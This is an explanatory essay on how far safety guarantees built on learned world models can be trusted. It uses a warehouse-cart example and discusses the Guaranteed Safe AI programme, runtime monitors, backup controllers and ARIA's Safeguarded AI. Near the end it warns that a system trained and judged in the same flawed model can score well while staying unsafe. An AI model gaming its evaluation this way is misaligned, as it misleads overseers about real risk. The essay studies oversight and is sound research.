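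Each coefficient $C_i$ depends only on how often the two distributions produce the parent values of one mechanism. Suppose logged carts are at the loading dock in 10% of steps and accelerate hard in 10%, but do both in 0.001%. Under a new policy, both shares stay at 10%, but carts do both in 5% of steps, so the ratio for the combination is 5,000. If an automatic door responds only to whether a cart is at the dock, and the cart's acceleration depends only on its command, the ratio for each mechanism is 1.

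The saving disappears if the assumed structure is wrong. If a metal plate makes the dock slippery, location is also a parent of the next speed, and the model needs data on the rare combination itself. This may be why the models in AnyGoal did better on free movement than on contact, where a block's motion depends on the agent's position as well as its own. The parents may also be impossible to identify from the log. If heavily loaded carts always used one aisle, there is no way to tell from the data whether the load or the aisle slowed them down.

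### What capable agents must have learned

Two theorems seem to avoid these assumptions, because they show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model. Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a single decision and knows how its environment has changed. The changes are *interventions*, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value, and random mixtures of them. For almost all environments, the best decisions under every such mixture determine the causal structure and probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's score. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate causal model, whose error grows in proportion to the regret.

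The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether the floor is wet. The floor is normally wet with probability $p$, and with probability $q$ somebody pours water on it, so the overall chance that it is wet is $q+(1-q)p$. If the agent's guess switches from dry to wet at $q=0.375$, this chance must be 1/2 at that point, so $p=0.2$.

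The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes a cart choosing where to drive. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that do act on their environment. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and it can reach any state from any other. The agent receives goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

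$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) sets out a version in which one goal might be to stop on at most $k$ of 100 braking attempts, and the other to stop on more than $k$. If braking works nine times in ten, a capable agent switches to the first goal when $k$ reaches about 90.

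With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$, the error in that probability is at most 0.045. For an accident with a probability of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.0015, which is 15 times the probability, so even a capable agent may know little about rare events. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not learn the transition probabilities at all, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still contain no information about them.

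Nayebi extends the result to agents that act randomly and whose regret is low only on average over the test goals. The average gives equal weight to all transitions, so an agent can have low average regret and still be wrong about the ramp. Nayebi also points out that an agent doesn't have to learn a distinction that the goals never test.

Richens and his co-authors' two results assume an agent that is already competent, so they don't show that training on a given dataset produces one. If no logged cart crossed the ramp, the log is the same whether or not carts stall there, so training produces the same agent either way. That agent can't satisfy the theorem's condition in both cases when $n$ is large and $\delta$ is small. Richens and Everitt make the same point about causal models, which no agent can learn if its training data don't identify them.

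The experiments in the 2025 paper don't fill this gap, because the agents learned from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where a long enough run visits all 100 state-action pairs. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals, even though every agent failed completely on some goals.

### Evidence for the assumptions

Training data can refute some assumptions. With 100 points and noise of 0.1, the curvature of $y=x^2$ between 0 and 1 is more than seven standard errors from zero, which is enough to reject a straight line. But the same data can't distinguish $y=x^2$ from a curve that follows it up to $x=1$ and stays flat afterwards. Held-out data from the same range don't help, because the two curves are identical there. This is a serious objection to any guarantee that relies on the form of the dynamics outside the data.

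The usual reply is that the evidence can come from outside the training data. In the cart formula, $\theta_2$ is the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the length of a time step, and physicists have measured gravity far more thoroughly than anyone could from a warehouse log. Their measurements justify the gravity term, but they don't justify leaving other effects out of the formula. If the motor reaches its maximum force at a slope of 4.5 degrees, the formula can be accurate on gentler slopes and fail on a 5-degree ramp.

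Interventions provide evidence that passive records may lack. Varying the braking command independently of speed would rule out the two wrong models in the table, and assigning heavy loads to aisles at random would separate the effect of the load from that of the aisle. Richens and Everitt note that causal structure is in general impossible to identify without interventions or further assumptions.

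An engineer can also test the assumption under a deliberate shift, for example by fitting the formula on slopes of up to 2 degrees and predicting the cart's behaviour at 3 and 4 degrees. Wrong predictions would show that the formula is wrong, while correct ones would make it more credible. But with the motor limit at 4.5 degrees, the formula would pass both tests and the cart would still stall on the ramp.

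Only a test on the ramp would reveal that limit, but assumptions can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the new policy uses ten loads and ten approach speeds, and the dynamics are deterministic. Without further assumptions, the engineer has to test all 100 combinations. If reducing the load or increasing the approach speed can never cause a stall, one successful crossing with the heaviest load at the lowest speed rules out stalls in all 100.

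## Judging a guarantee that rests on a learned world model

If a supplier tells a warehouse that its world model is 99.8% accurate and that the carts can therefore switch to a new route, an assessor first has to find out which policy the 99.8% applies to. Wang and colleagues offer a template for claims like this, which requires the operating assumptions and model version, what the method changes, the metric and test distribution, and the deepest consequence that the study demonstrated. If any of these is missing, they mark the claim as incomplete instead of guessing what is missing.

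A guarantee about a policy needs more detail, because the same model can have very different errors under different policies. It should state:

- the distribution of the data, meaning which policy produced the transitions, how many there are, and whether they are independent
- the loss, since a small error in pixels or metres limits the error in return only with a further argument
- the policies covered, which may be one policy fixed in advance, a set of policies, or whatever a planner chooses
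- the horizon
- the coverage figure and how somebody obtained it
- the assumptions about the dynamics, including that they haven't changed since the data were collected
- what the system does when a monitor finds that the model and reality disagree

How the coverage coefficient was obtained matters as much as its size. If the log contains only one ramp transition, a coefficient estimated at 1,000 could actually be 100,000.

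### Two claims about the cart

The supplier chose its model from a million candidates, and the model predicted 10,000 independent logged transitions correctly. With 99% confidence, the model's error on logged data is therefore below 0.0018, which the supplier rounds to 99.8% accuracy. The table compares this claim with one an engineer could make after running the new policy.

| | Claim from the log | Claim from test runs |
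|---|---|---|
| Data | 10,000 transitions from the logging policy, no mistakes | 90 complete episodes of the new policy, no mistakes |
| Loss | Wrong next state, per step | Any wrong prediction, per episode |
| Policies covered | "Any route" | The new policy, fixed before the test |
| Horizon | Not stated | 50 steps |
| Coverage | Not stated (the true coefficient is 1,000) | Not needed, since the data come from the policy itself |
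| Dynamics | Not stated | Deterministic and unchanged since the test |
| Response to a mismatch | Not stated | The cart brakes, and the claim lapses until a new test |
| What follows for the new policy | Error of at most 1.8 | Predicted deliveries per episode off by at most 0.05 on average, with 99% confidence |

The claim from the log is true of the logging policy but fails for the new route, because an error limit of 1.8 allows every prediction to be wrong. There is a 37% chance that the log contains no ramp transitions, in which case the model that treats the ramp as level floor would get the same 99.8%.

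The claim from test runs holds only for a repaired model, since the faulty one would make a mistake in the first episode. Even with the repaired model, up to 5% of episodes could contain a wrong prediction. If one wrong prediction can send a cart off the loading dock, the assessor needs a claim based on counting accidents instead of deliveries. The 90 episodes contained no mismatch, so they provide no evidence that braking works after one.

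### How far the evidence reaches

Wang and colleagues sort evidence by how close it comes to real consequences. Model-level evidence concerns the model's predictions, and planning-level evidence concerns how a planner uses them, such as whether it ranks routes correctly. Behaviour-level evidence comes from executed actions and includes collisions and near misses. Operational evidence concerns a long-running deployment as it changes, including how quickly a monitor detects a fault, how long recovery takes, and whether an update makes the system worse.

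The log provides only model-level evidence. The test runs add behaviour-level evidence if somebody also records the deliveries and near misses, but they provide no evidence about recovery. Similarly, Wang and colleagues classify the results of OccWorld, which predicts the space that traffic will occupy, as model-level and planning-level. Those results come from scoring planned trajectories offline, so they don't establish that a car driven by the model would be safe.

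A separate scale records whether a study isolated the world model, tested a neighbouring component, tested the whole system, or only supplied background. A fleet's year without a collision is behaviour-level evidence about the whole system, but a low speed limit may have prevented collisions despite a faulty model, and the fleet may have collisions if the limit is raised. Wang and colleagues cite 163 works and list among their main limitations that few studies trace the whole chain from a prediction to its consequence.

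### Guaranteed Safe AI

These distinctions matter most when a safety proof depends on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, because testing alone can miss serious failures. It proposes a family of approaches, each with three parts. A *world model* predicts how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, for example that no cart enters an aisle where somebody is working. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

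The AI system can remain a black box, so trust in the guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their levels to a ramp that no cart in the logs has crossed.

| Level | World model | Basis for a prediction about the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None that an assessor can inspect |
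| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | However the network happens to extrapolate |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed | The candidate mechanisms and their prior probabilities |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' knowledge of slopes and motors |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Physics, plus measurements of this cart and ramp |
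| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | None needed |

Most of the learned simulators tested in AnyGoal and similar benchmarks would be at Level 1. Level 5 avoids the coverage problem, but few useful specifications hold in every world. For example, it can be true in every world that the software never commands more than two metres per second, but the cart may still exceed that speed by rolling downhill.

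Even Level 4 needs data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the laws of physics alone don't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. For the cart, the equivalent facts would include the grip of the ramp's surface and the motor's maximum force.

### A correct proof about the wrong warehouse

A verifier can correctly prove that the shortcut always leads to a delivery in the model that treats the ramp as level floor, even though the real cart stalls. A later defence of the programme, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, quotes Andrew Dickson's more general objection that such proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world.

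In a forum discussion that shares the title of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader suggested that the ideal guarantee would be like those of learning theory, which hold for any data distribution that stays the same between training and testing. But a new policy breaks that condition. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that the distribution will shift, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations.

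A guarantee could allow for model error as follows. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. The policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a 50-step episode, the cart model's error of 0.0001 on the logged data gives a probability of 99.5%. Its error of 0.1 under the new policy gives 0.5%, which is still too high because every episode crosses the ramp and goes wrong.

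The formula holds only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the chance of a mistake at each step, given that none has happened so far. If $\varepsilon$ is instead the average error over the policy's occupancy distribution, only the weaker bound $1-n\varepsilon$ holds. For example, a model that makes exactly one mistake in half of all 50-step episodes, and none in the rest, has an average error of 0.01. The formula would give at least 60.5% of episodes free of mistakes, but the true share is 50%.

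Testing alone can't show the levels of safety that the programme's supporters have in mind. In the same forum discussion, one of them gave one catastrophic event per millennium as an example of a reasonable threshold. Demonstrating this with 99% confidence would take about 4,600 years of operation without a catastrophe, or 4.6 years with 1,000 independent copies in representative conditions. This supports using a model, but it also means most of the assurance has to come from assumptions about the dynamics.

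Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. An assessor can challenge an explicit assumption more easily, but it may still be false.

They also suggest Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over many theories instead of choosing one. But a log without ramp crossings can't change the relative probability of two theories that differ only on the ramp. The designer's prior still determines that relative probability, so any verified limit that depends on it also depends on the prior.

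### A cautious model instead of an exact one

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees or 49. The aim is a *sound over-approximation*, a model whose set of possible outcomes always includes the real one. The verifier then checks that every outcome in the set meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which may be too complex for a model that is both accurate and interpretable.

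A seemingly cautious cart model might predict that a cart told to climb a ramp ends each step somewhere between its starting point and where it would be on level floor. This range includes a stall, so the verifier can no longer prove that the shortcut leads to a delivery. But the range excludes rolling backwards, so a proof that nobody at the foot of the ramp is in danger would be wrong.

Caution therefore still depends on coverage. The real outcome must lie inside the predicted set wherever the deployed policy takes the cart, and logged data can confirm this only where the logged carts went. Elsewhere, the set must be based on physics or be very wide. For example, weighted conformal prediction produced a region covering the whole space when the log contained a single ramp transition.

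If the sets are too wide, the verifier can't approve any useful action. In the forum discussion, a critic warned that this would paralyse the system. The respondent conceded that the most likely failure is a system that does nothing, but added that some valuable tasks probably avoid the problem, such as installing solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures.

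Other critics doubt that the approach can work at all. One, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be feasible without being vacuous. Another, commenting on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that caution adds little because most of the difficulty lies in predicting the world well. Whether the approach can work probably depends on the domain. Engineers can justify a narrow set of outcomes for a cart on a measured slope, but justifying one for how people react to an AI system's advice is much harder.

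The defence also includes the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. Its developers approximated the contact between ball and soft rubber with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The robot's performance is evidence that a rough model can be useful, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. According to the post, the approximation has no certified error bound.

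### Monitoring and fallback

The other main reply is to check the model while the system runs. If observations contradict the model's predictions, the system switches to a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off may be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car. In their driving example, the backup has to meet fewer safety rules and uses world models with weaker assumptions.

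Unlike the runtime signals that a model computes from its own predictions, this check uses what actually happened, so it can expose a mistake that every network in an ensemble shares, but only after the mistake has occurred. A cart that moves more slowly than predicted on the ramp can still brake, but at the edge of the loading dock, the cart may already be falling when the first mismatch appears.

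*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design that tries to act earlier, the *black-box simplex* architecture. An advanced controller stays in charge only while a simpler baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier has to check this over a short period of at least two time steps, which is easier than proving that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. However, the verifier must predict whether the baseline controller could recover from states that the advanced controller has chosen, so the data or the physics must cover the baseline controller's actions in those states. For example, thousands of logged stops on a level floor provide little evidence that the brakes will hold on a slope.

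A backup also adds less protection when its data has the same gaps as the model's. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most $1/n$, both fail with probability at most $1/n^2$. If the cart's model and its backup would each fail in 5% of episodes, independence would give a combined failure rate of 0.25%. If both fail on the ramp because neither was developed with data from slopes, the combined rate could be as high as 5%. An assessor should ask to see the backup tested after deliberately provoked mismatches.

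The monitor must also avoid too many false alarms. If its predicted region contains the real outcome 99% of the time, independently at each step, then about 39% of 50-step episodes will trigger the backup even when the model has no fault. Widening the region reduces false alarms but also causes the monitor to miss more real faults.

Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantees here are conditional on the world model and a monitor checks part of that condition. The critic who dismissed sound over-approximations thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee, which would be a fair objection if the guarantee were unconditional. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This suits policies that keep changing, provided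 that each new policy gets new evidence.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. In November 2025, it announced that it would now broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems that use them, because frontier AI had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025).

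In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann puts the money moved at £18 million. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

The new plan aims to let AI agents produce formal models and proofs much faster and at a much larger scale. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Faster proofs would not supply missing data about the world, such as what happens on an unvisited ramp. The initial focus on cybersecurity partly avoids this problem because a program's behaviour follows from its code, although its hardware and users can still behave unexpectedly.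 The plan also includes runtime monitoring, which would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment.

### How assessors stand in 2026

Public authorities currently have little to rely on when judging a world model. In a July 2026 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment. Some benchmarks, such as VBench, measure visual quality and smoothness but not whether a scene obeys physical laws. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness for planning, but a model can score highly on them and still reason poorly about physics or lack robustness.

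The brief discloses that HAI has received funding from Nvidia and Google, and that one of its authors, Fei-Fei Li, runs the world-model company World Labs. The brief's finding that current benchmarks are inadequate doesn't obviously benefit those companies, so these ties are not a strong reason to doubt it.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against using the same learned model to train a system and to judge it. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still score well when tested in it. They want independent evaluators and test conditions that the developer doesn't set. Evaluators of a world model also need independent data, because an outside laboratory that trained its own model on the same cart log could repeat the mistake on the ramp. Until better methods exist, Zhang and colleagues want current safety rules to keep requiring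 rigorous field tests.

Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns the HAI brief into requirements for designers, buyers and auditors. Because it builds on the brief, it doesn't independently confirm the findings. It requires validation for a model's intended use instead of its type, and a time-stamped log that links each action to the sensor readings and estimated state it was based on. It also covers where the model stops being reliable, what the system does there, and who can stop the deployment.

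For this to work, "intended use" needs a precise definition. The old and new cart policies have the same intended use, delivering boxes in the same warehouse, but the faulty model's error is a thousand times as high under the new policy. A validation requirement would miss this difference unless it specified the policy and required a new check whenever the policy changed.
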